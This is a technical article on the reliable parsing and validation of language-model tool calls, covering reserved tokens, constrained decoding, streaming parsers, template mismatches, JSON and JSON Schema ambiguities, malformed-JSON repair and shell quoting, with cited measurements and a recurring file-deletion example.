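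Even a well-trained model can write a reserved token in the wrong place. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), Qwen3-32B was writing a rare token in a file path when its most likely next token was the marker that opens a new turn. On one engine, that marker had a probability of 28 percent and the correct character had 7 percent. The engine's next release excluded all reserved tokens while a call was open, except the one that closes the call and those that end the reply. The request that had failed then produced a complete and correct call. In six sampled runs, the new version lost no calls, while the old one had lost three.

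The last remedy is a grammar that forbids the closing tag inside values. llama.cpp's parser has a rule called `until`, which reads characters up to the first occurrence of a given delimiter. Every reply can then be parsed in only one way, but the model can no longer write the README sentence. If a mask enforces the grammar, the sentence can be cut off without an error. When the model writes `</arg>` in the middle of the sentence, the engine treats it as the end of the value and then allows only `</call>`, so the call is valid but writes only half the sentence. An unusual closing tag makes this rarer, although documentation of the format will still contain the tag.

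| Remedy | Can a value contain the closing tag? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Escaping | Yes | The model forgets to escape, or a program decodes twice |
| Length prefix | Yes | The model miscounts |
| Reserved token | Yes, in ordinary tokens | A parser works on text and cannot see the difference |
| Forbidding the tag | No | The value ends early |

A JSON string between reserved tokens works well for files, messages and other free text, because escaping keeps characters in the text from ending the string early and the reserved tokens mark where the call begins and ends. The file manager's delete commands never need to contain a tag, so forbidding tags in them is enough.

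### Calls in prose and reasoning

If a user asks how the `write_readme` tool works, a helpful answer may include a sample call. A parser that searches the whole reply for tags will extract the sample, and the application will run it. Constrained decoding can make this worse, because an engine that switches modes at the opening tag will do so even when the tag is part of an explanation, forcing the model to complete a real call.

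Reasoning text poses the same risk, because a model may draft a call there and then decide against it. Red Hat describes parsers that take arguments from the reasoning instead of the actual call. The server should first separate the reasoning from the answer, then accept calls only where the format permits them.

Channels make this separation explicit. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports a case in which gpt-oss-120b wrote a tool call with a stray channel marker after the tool's name. The parser read the name, the marker and the word "commentary" as one long tool name, and the call failed. The model attributed the error to its own usage and moved the call to the analysis channel, where the software did not run it.

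These errors disappeared when the researchers served the same model with a corrected build of vLLM, so the fault was in the server's handling of the format. Separately, automatic retries after such errors raised the share of tasks solved at the first attempt from 42 to 64.64 percent, compared with 62 percent on the model's own fact sheet. Without the retries, the parsing fault would have made the model seem much weaker.

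Some applications deliberately search ordinary text for calls. *PDE-Agents* (2026), which describes a system for engineering simulations, had to handle Qwen2.5-Coder models that wrote calls as plain JSON in the answer. Its software tries four steps in turn:

1. Parse the whole answer as JSON.
2. Take JSON from a Markdown code block.
3. Take the first passage in braces.
4. Repair truncated JSON by adding closing brackets.

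A fallback that searches the text for tool calls recovers calls that the application would otherwise lose, but it may mistake a sample call in a code block for a real one. It can also bypass a checker that runs earlier in the chain. If the server reports no calls, the checker has nothing to reject, and the fallback can then find a call in the text and run it. The checker therefore has to come after every step that can extract a call.

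### Streaming

Many servers send a reply in small pieces, called deltas, while the model is still generating it. A streaming parser has to process each delta before the rest of the reply is available. If a delta ends in `</ar`, those characters could be the start of a closing tag or part of the value, so the parser has to hold them back until more text arrives. Modular's parser does this with possible opening markers.

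The parsed result should not depend on how the server divides the reply into deltas, but Poolside found that it sometimes did. Its models write tagged calls in the style of the GLM models, and Poolside tried to parse them with open-source parsers. These parsers relied on every delta containing exactly one token. A delta can contain several under speculative decoding, where a fast method proposes a few tokens and the main model checks them together. The server may also merge deltas when the model writes faster than the recipient reads.

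If one of these larger deltas contained a boundary token followed by more text, the old parsers silently dropped that text. For example, if a delta contained both the marker that ends the reasoning and the start of a call, the parser registered the end of the reasoning but lost the start of the call. From the outside, it looked as if the model had misused its reserved tokens.

Another fault occurred in a parser that checked whether the model had finished reasoning by searching the entire prompt for a marker that closes a reasoning block. Poolside's models keep their earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the parser found an old marker and treated the current reasoning as finished. Poolside wrote a version that searches only the current turn and contributed corrected parsers for both faults to vLLM.

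Poolside explains that each parser had been written for one chat template and relied on its particular features. Other users rarely ran into the combinations that caused problems, so the faults had often gone unnoticed or unreported. A parser that works with one model may fail with another whose calls look the same.

When a reply containing several calls is streamed, the recipient also has to know which call each delta belongs to, so servers usually number the calls. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in model-serving software, describes a proxy that replaced the server's numbers with its own, restarting from zero at every delta. Every call was therefore numbered zero, and the arguments ran together into one malformed string. The catalogue recommends keeping the original numbers or maintaining a count across deltas.

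An application can display a text answer as it arrives, but it should assemble a complete tool call, parse it once as a whole, and only then pass it to the checker. A developer can test a streaming parser by splitting one reply at every possible point and comparing each result with the parse of the whole reply.

### When the template and the parser do not match

Some mismatches cause obvious errors, so the developer at least learns that something is wrong. *Same Error, Different Recovery* reports that llama.cpp returned a server error for 34 of 85 pilot requests because it could not parse Llama-3.1-8B's calls. vLLM and another server, SGLang, rejected that model's conversation history when a turn contained several calls.

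Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, studied mismatches that produce no error. They ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on vLLM. The documentation recommended a parser called Hermes for the Qwen2.5 family, but that recommendation was not based on separate tests of the Coder models. A volunteer had written another parser and chat template for Qwen2.5-Coder. Wang and Sang tried all four combinations of parser and template on 200 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool calls, and counted the replies in which the server found a call.

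| | Documented template | Dedicated template |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes parser | 0 | 0 |
| Dedicated parser | 0 | 196 |

A developer who replaced only the parser or only the template would have seen no improvement and might have concluded that the replacement was useless. Replacing both raised the model's score on single Python calls from 0.00 to 0.96 and its score on longer conversations from 0.00 to 0.19.

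With the documented setup, 166 of the model's 200 replies contained a tool call, written as a JSON object that named an available tool and supplied arguments. The server still returned an empty `tool_calls` list and status code 200, which means success. An application that checks only the list cannot distinguish these replies from ones in which the model decided not to call a tool.

They found the same pattern on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a model serves simulated shop customers. Across 115 tasks, the documented setup ran no calls, while the dedicated one ran 636. The documented setup missed text that looked like a call in 789 turns, always because the text lacked the surrounding tags that Hermes expects. Yet the dedicated setup solved only 10 tasks, compared with 7 for the documented one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

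To check whether the parser itself was faulty, Wang and Sang replayed 4,254 replies and found none that it had rejected but should have accepted under its own rules. The parser and the template both worked as designed, but they were designed for different formats.

A mismatch can also hide differences between models. Wang and Sang gave 100 coding problems to each of five Qwen2.5-Coder models, which ranged from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The server reported no calls for any of them, but the raw replies contained apparent calls to the right tool for 0, 4, 21, 36 and 80 problems, from the smallest model to the largest. For Qwen3 models, whose format matches Hermes, the server missed at most two such calls per 100 problems.

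A mismatched parser also affects reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own actions. Over 150 training steps, replacing only the parser raised tool executions from 10 to 16,844. The training software had its own list of parsers, so installing the correct one in the server would have had no effect. The additional tool use did not visibly improve test results. The model trained with the correct parser solved 427 of 542 problems, and the model trained with the mismatched parser solved 430.

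The study shows that a server can lose every tool call without reporting an error. It does not show how common such mismatches are in current deployments, because its models are small and no longer new, its training result comes from a single run, and its serving results all come from one version of vLLM. Lost calls are easy to test for. Wang and Sang provide a 98-line script that sends a standard request, checks that a call comes back with the right name and readable arguments, and then repeats the request with tool use made compulsory. Operators should run a check like this whenever the model, template or server changes, and keep the raw replies so they can trace missing calls.

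### One definition for the decoder and the parser

A mismatch is less likely if the software builds the decoding grammar and the parser from the same definition. In llama.cpp, a developer describes the format once, as a parsing expression grammar, and the software generates both from it. When ochafik (2025) proposed moving all of llama.cpp's formats to this approach, the program had about 25 separately written parsers, which were hard to maintain and had bugs that were often hard to reproduce. The aim was for the parser to be able to parse anything the decoding engine allows a model to generate.

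llama.cpp later extended the idea to the chat template. Its software fills in the template twice with one small change, for example with one argument and then with two, and compares the outputs to find the markers. From these comparisons it builds the parser and, where tools are present, the grammar. All three parts then follow the same format, which would prevent the kind of mismatch that Wang and Sang measured. A few templates still need hand-written handling, including the one for gpt-oss, and the software corrects its analysis of several others with special rules.

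The two outputs can still differ. A parsing expression grammar can require that some text does not come next, but the decoding grammar has no equivalent, so the llama.cpp project advises developers to avoid such rules. A separate converter generates the decoding grammar for arguments with a schema. If the schema allows any text in an unquoted value, that converter could produce the ambiguous `<arg>` rule shown earlier. When the pattern contains `.*`, llama.cpp therefore uses the grammar from the parser's own definition, in which the value stops at the closing tag.

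Other projects keep separate definitions and try to make them agree. XGrammar's *Tool Calling and Reasoning* describes a function that builds a model's decoding grammar from its list of tools, and XGrammar's *Builtin Structural Tag* lists ready-made formats for Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and gpt-oss. NVIDIA's Dynamo can use XGrammar's formats to make decoding match its own tool parser, but operators must turn this on. vLLM has a shared framework for parsing streamed calls and reasoning, and many parsers for individual models.

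If the grammar and the parser are defined separately, any update can break the match between them, so the operator needs to test them together. A mistake in a single shared definition affects both in the same way, and the engine can then force the model to write exactly what the parser will misread. The README example is therefore worth keeping as a permanent test that the text reaching the file, including the closing tag, is the text the model was asked to write.

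## Turning JSON arguments into one set of values

After locating a tool call, the software usually has to parse its arguments as JSON. JSON's official grammar is unambiguous except in details that don't affect the data, such as which bracket a space between two brackets belongs to. Two programs can still get different values from the same valid arguments, because the standards define which texts are valid JSON but leave the meaning of some of them open.

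TC39's *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, from the committee that standardises JavaScript, covers only syntax. It includes the sentence "JSON itself specifies no behaviour", and people who exchange JSON have to agree separately on what their texts mean. Bray's (2017) *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* is the internet standard, RFC 8259. It has the same grammar and adds advice, much of it optional, on avoiding disagreements.

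Suppose the file manager now takes its arguments as JSON. The field `delete` names the files to remove, and `keep` lists the labels to spare:

```
{"delete": "all", "keep": ["signed", "drafts"]}
```

This call deletes files 4 to 8.

### Repeated names

RFC 8259 recommends that the names in an object be unique but does not require it. The following text is therefore valid JSON:

```
{"delete": "all", "keep": ["signed"], "keep": ["drafts"]}
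```

| What the parser does | Files kept | Files deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the last `keep` | 9 and 10 | 1 to 8 |
| Uses the first `keep` | 1 to 3 | 4 to 10 |
| Returns both, and the tool combines them | 1 to 3, 9 and 10 | 4 to 8 |
| Rejects the text | all | none |

According to Bray, many programs use only the last pair, others report an error, and some return every pair. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026) point out in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* that some parsers keep the first. If the checker keeps the first pair and the executor keeps the last, the checker approves a call that spares the signed files, but the executor deletes them.

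People have known about this problem for a long time. *JSON Lesson* (2013) compared three definitions of JSON and found that one had no rule on repeated names, one discouraged them, and JavaScript's let the later value overwrite the earlier one. Crockford (2013), in *JSON Duplicate Keys*, wrote that a strict ban would be ideal but was not possible. He suggested that parsers should reject repeated names or, failing that, use only the last one. RFC 8259 requires neither. In October 2025 a reader complained that even its recommendation contradicts TC39's standard, and the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025) shows that the complaint was rejected a day later.

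In 2017, the database CouchDB had a serious fault (CVE-2017-12635) because its Erlang and JavaScript parsers treated repeated names in a JSON object differently, which allowed an ordinary user to become an administrator. *A new experimental Go API for JSON* (Tsai, Martí and colleagues, 2025) cites this fault in arguing that parsers should reject repeated names by default.

I-JSON, short for "Internet JSON", removes the choice by forbidding repeated names within an object. Bray (2015), in *The I-JSON Message Format*, defines it as ordinary JSON with this and other restrictions. Programs must compare names after decoding escapes, so a name still counts as a repeat if one copy spells a letter as an escape code. Receivers may reject a text that breaks these rules, and a protocol can require them to. The standard defines a kind of message and sets no conformance test for software (Bray, 2015),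 so a tool's specification has to state that its arguments must be I-JSON.

The parser has to enforce this rule, because once an ordinary parser has discarded one copy of `keep`, the checker receives an object with a single `keep` and cannot detect the duplicate.

### Letter case and the MCP Go SDK

Most parsers treat `keep` and `Keep` as different names, but `encoding/json`, the Go language's original JSON library, ignores case when it fills in a program's declared fields. If a model writes `Keep`, a Go program using this library spares the listed files. A program that matches names exactly finds an unknown field and no `keep`, so it may delete everything.

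This difference caused a fault in the official Go software development kit (SDK) for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tool servers. The SDK parsed protocol messages with `encoding/json`, so it accepted field names in the wrong letter case, although the protocol defines the names exactly. It also read two rare Unicode characters, the long s and the kelvin sign, as ordinary s and k.

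OSV's *MCP Go SDK Vulnerable to Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity* (2026) explains that a proxy or policy program that looked for a field's exact name could miss a field that the SDK would act on. The TypeScript and Python SDKs would have rejected the same messages. The US government's vulnerability database published the fault on 25 February 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-27896 Detail* lists its severity as 7.0 (high) and places it in two categories, one for letter case and one for conflicting interpretations.

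The maintainers fixed the SDK in version 1.3.1 by switching to another library, `segmentio/encoding`, which distinguishes upper and lower case. However, that library ignored null characters, which are invisible, at the end of a name, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Go-Sdk package*. The SDK could again recognise a field that other programs would treat as unknown. A second fix followed, and Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz confirmed that version 0.5.4 of the library no longer ignores these characters.

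Both libraries broke the same rule, that two names match only if their decoded characters are identical. The replacement library would have passed a test that only tried different letter cases. A better test takes each declared name, generates many near misses by changing case, substituting look-alike letters or adding characters, and checks that the parser recognises none of them.

Go's own stricter library, `encoding/json/v2`, was still experimental in February 2026. It became part of the standard library in August with Go 1.27, according to the release notes from Go (2026). It matches names exactly unless the programmer asks for looser matching. With looser matching, the library reports an error if a name fits several fields but none exactly.

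### Numbers

JSON's grammar defines how to write a number but not how a program should store it. RFC 8259 lets each parser set its own limits on the size and precision of numbers. Many parsers use double-precision floating point, a 64-bit format that exactly represents every integer up to 2⁵³ − 1 (9,007,199,254,740,991) but rounds some larger ones.

Suppose a file's ID is 9007199254740993. A parser that reads integers exactly keeps that value, but one that uses double precision returns 9007199254740992, which may be the ID of another file. If the checker and the executor use different parsers, the checker could look up the permissions for one file while the executor deletes the other.

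Parsers also differ in which values they treat as numbers. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found that one official MCP SDK converts the string `"12"` to the number 12, while another rejects it. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) notes that Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against declared types, also converts between types by default. Python's standard JSON parser accepts `NaN` ("not a number") by default, although JSON's grammar excludes it, and reads `1e999` as infinity.

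I-JSON only partly settles these questions. It discourages numbers that exceed double precision but does not forbid them, and it recommends strings for larger numbers that must stay exact. A tool format should therefore add its own rules:

- IDs are strings. This also preserves leading zeros, which JSON does not allow in numbers.
- Amounts of money are whole numbers of cents, and the schema gives a minimum and a maximum well within the exact range.
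- The parser never converts a string to a number or a number to a string.

### Unicode forms

The same character can appear in a JSON string directly or as an escape. For example, `"é"` and `"\u00e9"` decode to the same string. A program that searches the undecoded text may treat them as different, and Bray warns of the same mistake in programs that compare names before decoding escapes. Applying every rule about names and values after decoding prevents this mistake.

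Some escapes do not stand for a character. UTF-16 encodes less common characters, such as emoji, as a pair of codes called surrogates. If a program cuts a string between the two, it leaves an unpaired surrogate. JSON's grammar allows an escape for an unpaired surrogate, but RFC 8259 describes the behavior of programs that receive one as unpredictable. They may disagree about the length of the string, or even crash. I-JSON forbids unpaired surrogates, as well as the code points that Unicode has permanently set aside as "noncharacters".

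Invalid bytes cause a similar problem. JSON sent between systems should use UTF-8, the most common way of storing text as bytes. When `encoding/json` finds bytes that are not valid UTF-8, it replaces them with a substitute character. Two file names that differ only in their invalid bytes can therefore become identical, and a checker might approve one file while the executor opens another. `encoding/json/v2` rejects such input.

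Even in I-JSON, the letter "é" can be written as one code point or as an "e" followed by a code point that adds the accent. The two look the same on screen, and some file systems treat them as the same file name, but they are different strings in I-JSON. Field names should use only ASCII letters, digits and underscores. For files, the model can give an ID instead of a name, or one program can convert all names to a single Unicode form before anything checks them.

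### Choosing and upgrading a strict parser

This table compares I-JSON with the default behaviour of Go's two libraries when they fill in a program's declared fields.

| Input | I-JSON | `encoding/json` | `encoding/json/v2` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated name | Forbidden | Accepted | Rejected |
| Name in the wrong letter case | A different name | Matches the declared field | A different name |
| Undeclared field | Advice is to ignore it | Ignored | Ignored |
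| Invalid UTF-8 | Forbidden | Damaged bytes replaced | Rejected |
| Integer above 2⁵³ − 1 | No promise that it stays exact | Exact in a large enough integer field, may be rounded in an untyped one | Exact in a large enough integer field, may be rounded in an untyped one |

Go's *Package json* describes v2's defaults as generally more secure but still advises care with large integers and unknown fields. The `RejectUnknownMembers` option makes the library reject undeclared fields.

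Tsai and colleagues, who developed `encoding/json/v2`, explain that they could not fix the behaviour of the original library, `encoding/json`, without breaking Go's compatibility promise. In Go 1.27, the original library runs on the new code but keeps its old behaviour, so developers have to switch to v2 to get the stricter defaults.

If the checker and the executor both use the old library, switching only one of them would create a mismatch, because the updated program would treat `Keep` as unknown while the other would still accept it. Go's *encoding/json/v2 Migration Guide* recommends `jsonsplit` for cautious upgrades. This tool can run both libraries on the same data and report any differences while the program continues to use the old result. Running both roughly doubles the work, but the developer can limit the check to a random sample of calls.

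### Defaults that only some programs fill in

After parsing the arguments, a program usually checks them against the tool's schema. Most tools use JSON Schema, a standard notation for describing JSON data. Even when every parser returns the same object, JSON Schema leaves some choices open.

A schema can give an optional field a default value. Suppose the file manager replaces `keep` with a simpler field:

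```
"keep_signed": {"type": "boolean", "default": true}
```

The model writes `{"delete": "all"}` and leaves out `keep_signed`. A program that fills in defaults adds `"keep_signed": true`, so the call deletes files 4 to 10. But JSON Schema does not require programs to fill in defaults. If a Go executor decodes the arguments without doing so, the missing boolean becomes false, and the call also deletes the signed files. Writing `null` doesn't help, because `encoding/json/v2` also decodes `null` as false for an ordinary boolean field.

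Models often leave out optional fields. In November 2026, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz had six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each make 40 calls to a tool with an optional field that had a default value. Five of the six models omitted the field in every call. OpenAI's strict mode, which follows the schema more closely than its default mode, always produced complete calls.

They also surveyed schemas that developers had deployed. They collected 5,778 tools, with 4,693 distinct schemas, from the 100 most-used MCP servers in the Smithery registry and six official reference servers. They ran each schema through two common validators under two versions of JSON Schema, comparing a call that omitted the fields with defaults to the same call after filling in the defaults.

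The components produced different arguments or verdicts for 558 of the 4,693 schemas (11.9 percent), found on 64 servers. For 17 of these, the validators disagreed about whether the schema itself was valid. The other 541 differed because of defaults.

The 11.9 percent measures how many schemas allow such a difference, not how many systems have one. A system is affected only if one of its programs fills in defaults and another does not. Many tools may also apply the same default in their own code, so the final action is the same either way. But the figure excludes differences over undeclared fields, so the total could be higher.

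The simplest remedy is to make every field required and remove the defaults. The model then has to write `"keep_signed": true`, which the checker and the executor can both read. This makes calls slightly longer and requires the model to choose a value for every field. If a default is necessary, one program should write it into the arguments before the checker runs, and the executor should receive the completed object.

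Programs that parse a call and write it out again can also change a missing field. If an optional list is missing, a Go program may write it as `null` with the old library and as an empty list with v2. An executor that fills in defaults only for missing fields would then skip the default, because the field is now present. Developers should test what each program in the chain does with a missing field, `null` and an empty list.

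### Undeclared fields

In JSON Schema, an object schema accepts undeclared fields unless its author sets `additionalProperties` to false. Every schema in the survey accepted them at the top level. Pydantic and both of Go's libraries ignore such fields by default.

Bray recommends ignoring unknown fields in internet protocols so that designers can add new ones without breaking older software. This is sensible when the new field is a hint that older software can do without, but a field in a tool call may change the action. Suppose the executor's developers add a field called `include_archive`, which extends a deletion to archived files. A checker with the older schema would ignore the field and approve the deletion as if it excluded archived files, but the executor would delete them too.

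Ignoring unknown fields also hides ordinary mistakes. If the model writes `keep_singed` instead of `keep_signed`, a lenient program treats `keep_signed` as missing, while a strict one reports an unknown field, and the model can correct the spelling.

Tool schemas should therefore reject undeclared fields at every level of nesting, because setting `additionalProperties` to false on the outer object does not affect the objects inside it. Tsai and colleagues point out that in Go's old JSON library, the option for rejecting unknown fields stops working inside any data type that has its own parsing method.

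### Schema versions

Draft-07 and 2020-12 are both commonly used versions of JSON Schema. MCP's current rules make 2020-12 the default for any schema that does not specify a version. Almost none of the surveyed schemas specified one, and Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found that each SDK applies its own default.

In some cases the mismatch is easy to notice. In draft-07, the keyword `items` can hold a list of schemas, one for each position in an array. Version 2020-12 uses another keyword for this, and its validators rejected the whole schema when it used the old form. The draft-07 validators accepted the schema and checked the arguments. A checker that cannot load a schema should refuse the call, because skipping validation would let any arguments through.

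Other mismatches produce no error. Here is part of a schema for refunds, which refers to a shared definition and adds a limit:

```
"amount": {"$ref": "#/definitions/money", "maximum": 100}
```

A draft-07 validator ignores any keyword beside `$ref`, including a maximum, so it would allow a refund of 5,000 dollars, while a 2020-12 validator would apply the maximum. Every schema should name its version in the `$schema` field, and the checker and the executor should use the same copy of the schema and the same validator. Test calls on either side of each limit will show whether the validator enforces it.

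### Unions and discriminator fields

A union lets a field take one of several forms, which JSON Schema calls subschemas and programmers often call branches. Suppose the file manager's `delete` field can hold either of these objects:

```
By label:  {"name": string, "keep_newest": integer}    keep_newest is optional
By file:   {"name": string}
```

The object `{"name": "drafts"}` fits both branches, so `drafts` could be a label or a file name, as in the earlier command `delete drafts`. Some programs take the first branch that fits, while others take the closest fit, so the checker and the executor may choose different branches.

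JSON Schema has two main keywords for unions. With `anyOf`, an object is valid if it fits at least one branch, so `{"name": "drafts"}` passes without determining which branch was meant. With `oneOf`, an object must fit exactly one branch, so the validator rejects `{"name": "drafts"}` because it fits more than one. `oneOf` would reject every deletion here, because even an object with `keep_newest` fits the file branch, which accepts undeclared fields. A developer who sees correct calls fail might replace `oneOf` with `anyOf`, which removes the error message but leaves the ambiguity.

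Rejecting undeclared fields solves only part of the problem. The object `{"name": "drafts", "keep_newest": 1}` would then fit only the label branch, but `{"name": "drafts"}` would still fit both branches.

The full repair is a discriminator, a required field whose value identifies the branch:

```
{"oneOf": [
  {"type": "object",
   "properties": {"kind": {"const": "label"},
                  "name": {"type": "string"},
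                  "keep_newest": {"type": "integer"}},
   "required": ["kind", "name"],
   "additionalProperties": false},
  {"type": "object",
   "properties": {"kind": {"const": "file"},
                  "name": {"type": "string"}},
   "required": ["kind", "name"],
   "additionalProperties": false}
]}
```

Now `{"kind": "label", "name": "drafts"}` fits only the label branch, and `{"kind": "file", "name": "drafts"}` only the file branch. If the model leaves out `kind`, the object fits neither branch and the validator rejects it, so the discriminator must not have a default. Having the model write `kind` first also helps, because a constrained decoder can then allow only the fields of the chosen branch. The example leaves `keep_newest` optional for brevity, but the earlier advice about required fields applies to it too.

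The executor, too, has to choose the branch from `kind`. If it still infers the branch from the other fields, the discriminator has no effect on which branch runs.

Some providers reject unions in this form. In the November tests, Gemini and OpenAI's strict mode each rejected all 80 requests whose schema contained `oneOf`, while OpenAI's default mode accepted them. A designer can avoid the union by offering two tools, `delete_by_label` and `delete_file`. The tool's name then serves as the discriminator, and each tool has a simple schema.

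### Parsers that repair malformed JSON

Every example so far has been valid JSON, but models also produce text that breaks JSON's grammar, and many applications try to repair it. RFC 8259 allows parsers to accept text that is not JSON, while TC39 advises against this in its standard.

Some repairs are useful and carry little risk. In August 2026, Verma tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models with a schema in the prompt but without the providers' structured-output modes. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed validation. In 681 of the failures, the model put its answer in a Markdown code block, which made the text invalid JSON.

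Removing the code block markers made 48.0 percent of those 681 answers valid, or about 29 percent of all the failures. The others had another error, usually a text that was too long. The original error message reported only the invalid JSON, so a model that tried again would not have been told about the length. Repairing the JSON first and then validating it against the full schema reveals both errors.

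The alternative to repair is to ask the model again. In one of Verma's two sets of questions, each run needed at least three answers. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 3.04 attempts per run, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 7.96. Avoiding some of those retries saves significant time and money in a system that makes many calls.

Repair becomes dangerous when the program has to guess at missing content. Suppose the model's output stops in the middle of this call:

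```
{"delete": "all", "keep": ["signed", "dra
```

Several repairs produce valid JSON:

| Repair | Labels in `keep` | Files deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Close the open string and brackets | "signed" and "dra" | 4 to 10, unless the tool rejects the unknown label |
| Drop the unfinished label | "signed" | 4 to 10 |
| Drop the unfinished field | none | 1 to 10 |

The complete call would have kept the drafts, but any of these repairs can delete them. Malformed text has no parse tree under JSON's grammar, so a repair program has no correct tree to recover. It changes the text by its own rules, and programs with different rules can return different objects.

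Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz cut JSON arguments short at ten points and gave the truncated text to six parsers. When the cut fell inside the number 12, the partial parser in LangChain, a framework for building agents, returned the number 1. Another framework passed on the unparsed text as a string, and the strict Python and Go parsers rejected the input. LangChain's result is good enough to show progress on a screen, but not to run a call.

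Missing escapes also force a repair program to guess. Consider this text:

```
{"text": "Press "Save" to continue"}
```

One program might escape the inner quotation marks and recover the whole sentence, while another might end the string after "Press " and discard the rest. The whole sentence is probably the intended value, but a program can't confirm that from the text alone.

A parser can also be lenient by accident. According to Tsai and colleagues, Go programmers often read the first JSON value with the old library and don't check for anything after it. If the model writes two objects in a row, such a program acts on the first, while a strict parser rejects the whole text. The program should confirm that nothing but whitespace follows the value.

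For actions that are hard to undo, the only repair an application should make is to remove the wrapping around a complete JSON text, such as a single code block. It should reject truncated or otherwise malformed arguments and ask the model for a new call. The application should make any repair once, before the checker runs, and record both the original text and the result. If the checker and the executor each repair the text, they may work from different objects, even if both reject all invalid data afterward.

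Some repairs change valid JSON as well. *PDE-Agents* reports that Qwen3-Coder-Next sometimes wrote a tool's arguments as a string containing JSON instead of as an object. The system's tools now detect such strings and parse them again, repeatedly if necessary. This works when the tool expects an object, but if a field is supposed to hold text, such as the contents of a settings file, it could turn that text into an object. A program should therefore parse a string again only where the schema requires an object.

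## Commands written inside an argument

Even when every program reads the same values from a call's JSON, one of those values may be a command in another language, which a further program will parse. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has a tool for running shell commands. According to Google's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)*, the tool requires a string called `command`, which the agent runs with `bash -c`, or with PowerShell on Windows. Its arguments might look like this:

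```
{"command": "grep -c signed index.txt"}
```

The schema only requires `command` to be a string, so a mask built from it would allow any text there, including a shell command with a syntax error. Bash splits the string into a program and its arguments, and `grep` then interprets `signed` as a regular expression. The call therefore contains three languages, each with its own parser. Database tools often take SQL queries the same way.

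The problem can arise even if the model writes no shell command. Suppose the file manager has a `delete_file` tool with one field, `name`, and its executor builds a command line by putting `rm` in front of the name. For a file called `old drafts`, the shell receives `rm old drafts` and splits it at the spaces, so `rm` tries to delete two files, `old` and `drafts`. This happens even though the JSON could be parsed only one way and the checker received the right name.

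### Where the quotation marks disappear

Suppose a model prints a greeting using `python3 -c`, which runs its next argument as Python code. The model's command is correct, but a wrapper, the software that starts the shell, places it inside a second shell command.

| Step | Text after this step |
|---|---|
| The model writes a JSON string | `"python3 -c 'print(\"hi\")'"` |
| The JSON parser decodes it | `python3 -c 'print("hi")'` |
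| The wrapper puts it between double quotes | `bash -c "python3 -c 'print("hi")'"` |
| The outer shell removes the double quotes | `python3 -c 'print(hi)'` |
| The inner shell removes the single quotes | `print(hi)` |

The outer shell removes the quotation marks around `hi`. It reads one quoted piece that ends after `print(`, then the bare word `hi`, then another quoted piece, and joins them into one argument because no spaces separate them. The single quotes remain because they are ordinary characters inside double quotes.

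Python now looks for a variable called `hi` and reports that none exists. The model receives an error about its Python code, although the code was correct as the model wrote it.

Other texts produce the wrong result without raising an error. If the model writes `print("2026-10-12")` to print a date, Python receives `print(2026-10-12)`, does the subtraction and prints 2004.

Every parser removes one layer of quoting, so whichever program adds a parser also has to add a layer. The JSON layer balances here, because the model added backslashes and the JSON parser removed them. The wrapper added a shell without escaping the double quotes already in the command. It should have produced this:

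```
bash -c "python3 -c 'print(\"hi\")'"
```

The model could add those backslashes itself, but only if it had information about the wrapper. If there were no wrapper, the backslashes would reach Python as `print(\"hi\")`, which is a syntax error. No single way of writing the command works for every path, so the program that adds the wrapper should do the escaping, preferably with a library function for that specific shell.

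### What one extra parser costs

*QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) measured how often an extra layer breaks commands that models write. It gave models 56 tasks, each to be solved with one Bash command. The tasks cover 14 kinds of operation, such as writing a file, renaming files or making a Git commit. Each kind has one version with harmless text and three with difficult characters. One task is to create a file whose text contains a backslash, backticks, a dollar sign, both kinds of quotation mark and a line break. A program inspects the result, for example the exact bytes of the file, so any command that produces the right result passes.

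The experiment crossed two prompts with two ways of running the reply. One prompt told the model that its reply would run directly. The other told it that software would insert the reply between the double quotes of `bash -c "..."`, but gave no advice on quoting. Li and colleagues stored the replies and ran each of them both ways. GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, passed these percentages of the tasks:

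| What the prompt described | Reply run directly | Reply run through the added parser |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 94.6 | 30.4 |
| The added parser | 55.4 | 91.1 |

Both percentages in the upper row come from identical replies, so the added parser alone explains the fall from 94.6 to 30.4 percent. Across eight model configurations, this loss ranged from 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points. GPT-5.5 passed every task directly but only 28.6 percent through the added parser, so better commands did not prevent the loss. Even the harmless versions lost 28.6 to 57.1 points, because models also use double quotes and dollar signs in ordinary commands.

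GPT-5.6-sol rewrote its commands to suit the wrapper, and many of the rewritten commands failed when run directly. Comparing only 94.6 with 91.1 percent would miss this and suggest that the wrapper hardly matters. When the prompt mentioned the wrapper, six of the eight configurations recovered 30.4 to 60.7 points, while Qwen3.5-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite recovered none.

More reasoning helped only when the model knew about the wrapper. When Li and colleagues raised Claude Opus 4.8 from its lowest effort setting to its highest, its success rate with a wrapper it had been told about rose from 39.3 to 94.6 percent. For replies it wrote without being told, the success rate through the wrapper rose only from 28.6 to 30.4 percent.

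The wrapper in these tests was deliberately faulty, so the results do not show how often deployed systems lose commands this way. But it resembles what happens when a program sends a command to another computer with `ssh`, because a shell on the other computer parses the text again. Li and colleagues replayed the direct-execution replies through `ssh` and found the same loss in seven configurations and a one-task difference in the eighth. Pasting the replies into JSON without escaping them caused a loss of 51.8 to 66.1 points in the six configurations tested, while using a JSON library caused none.

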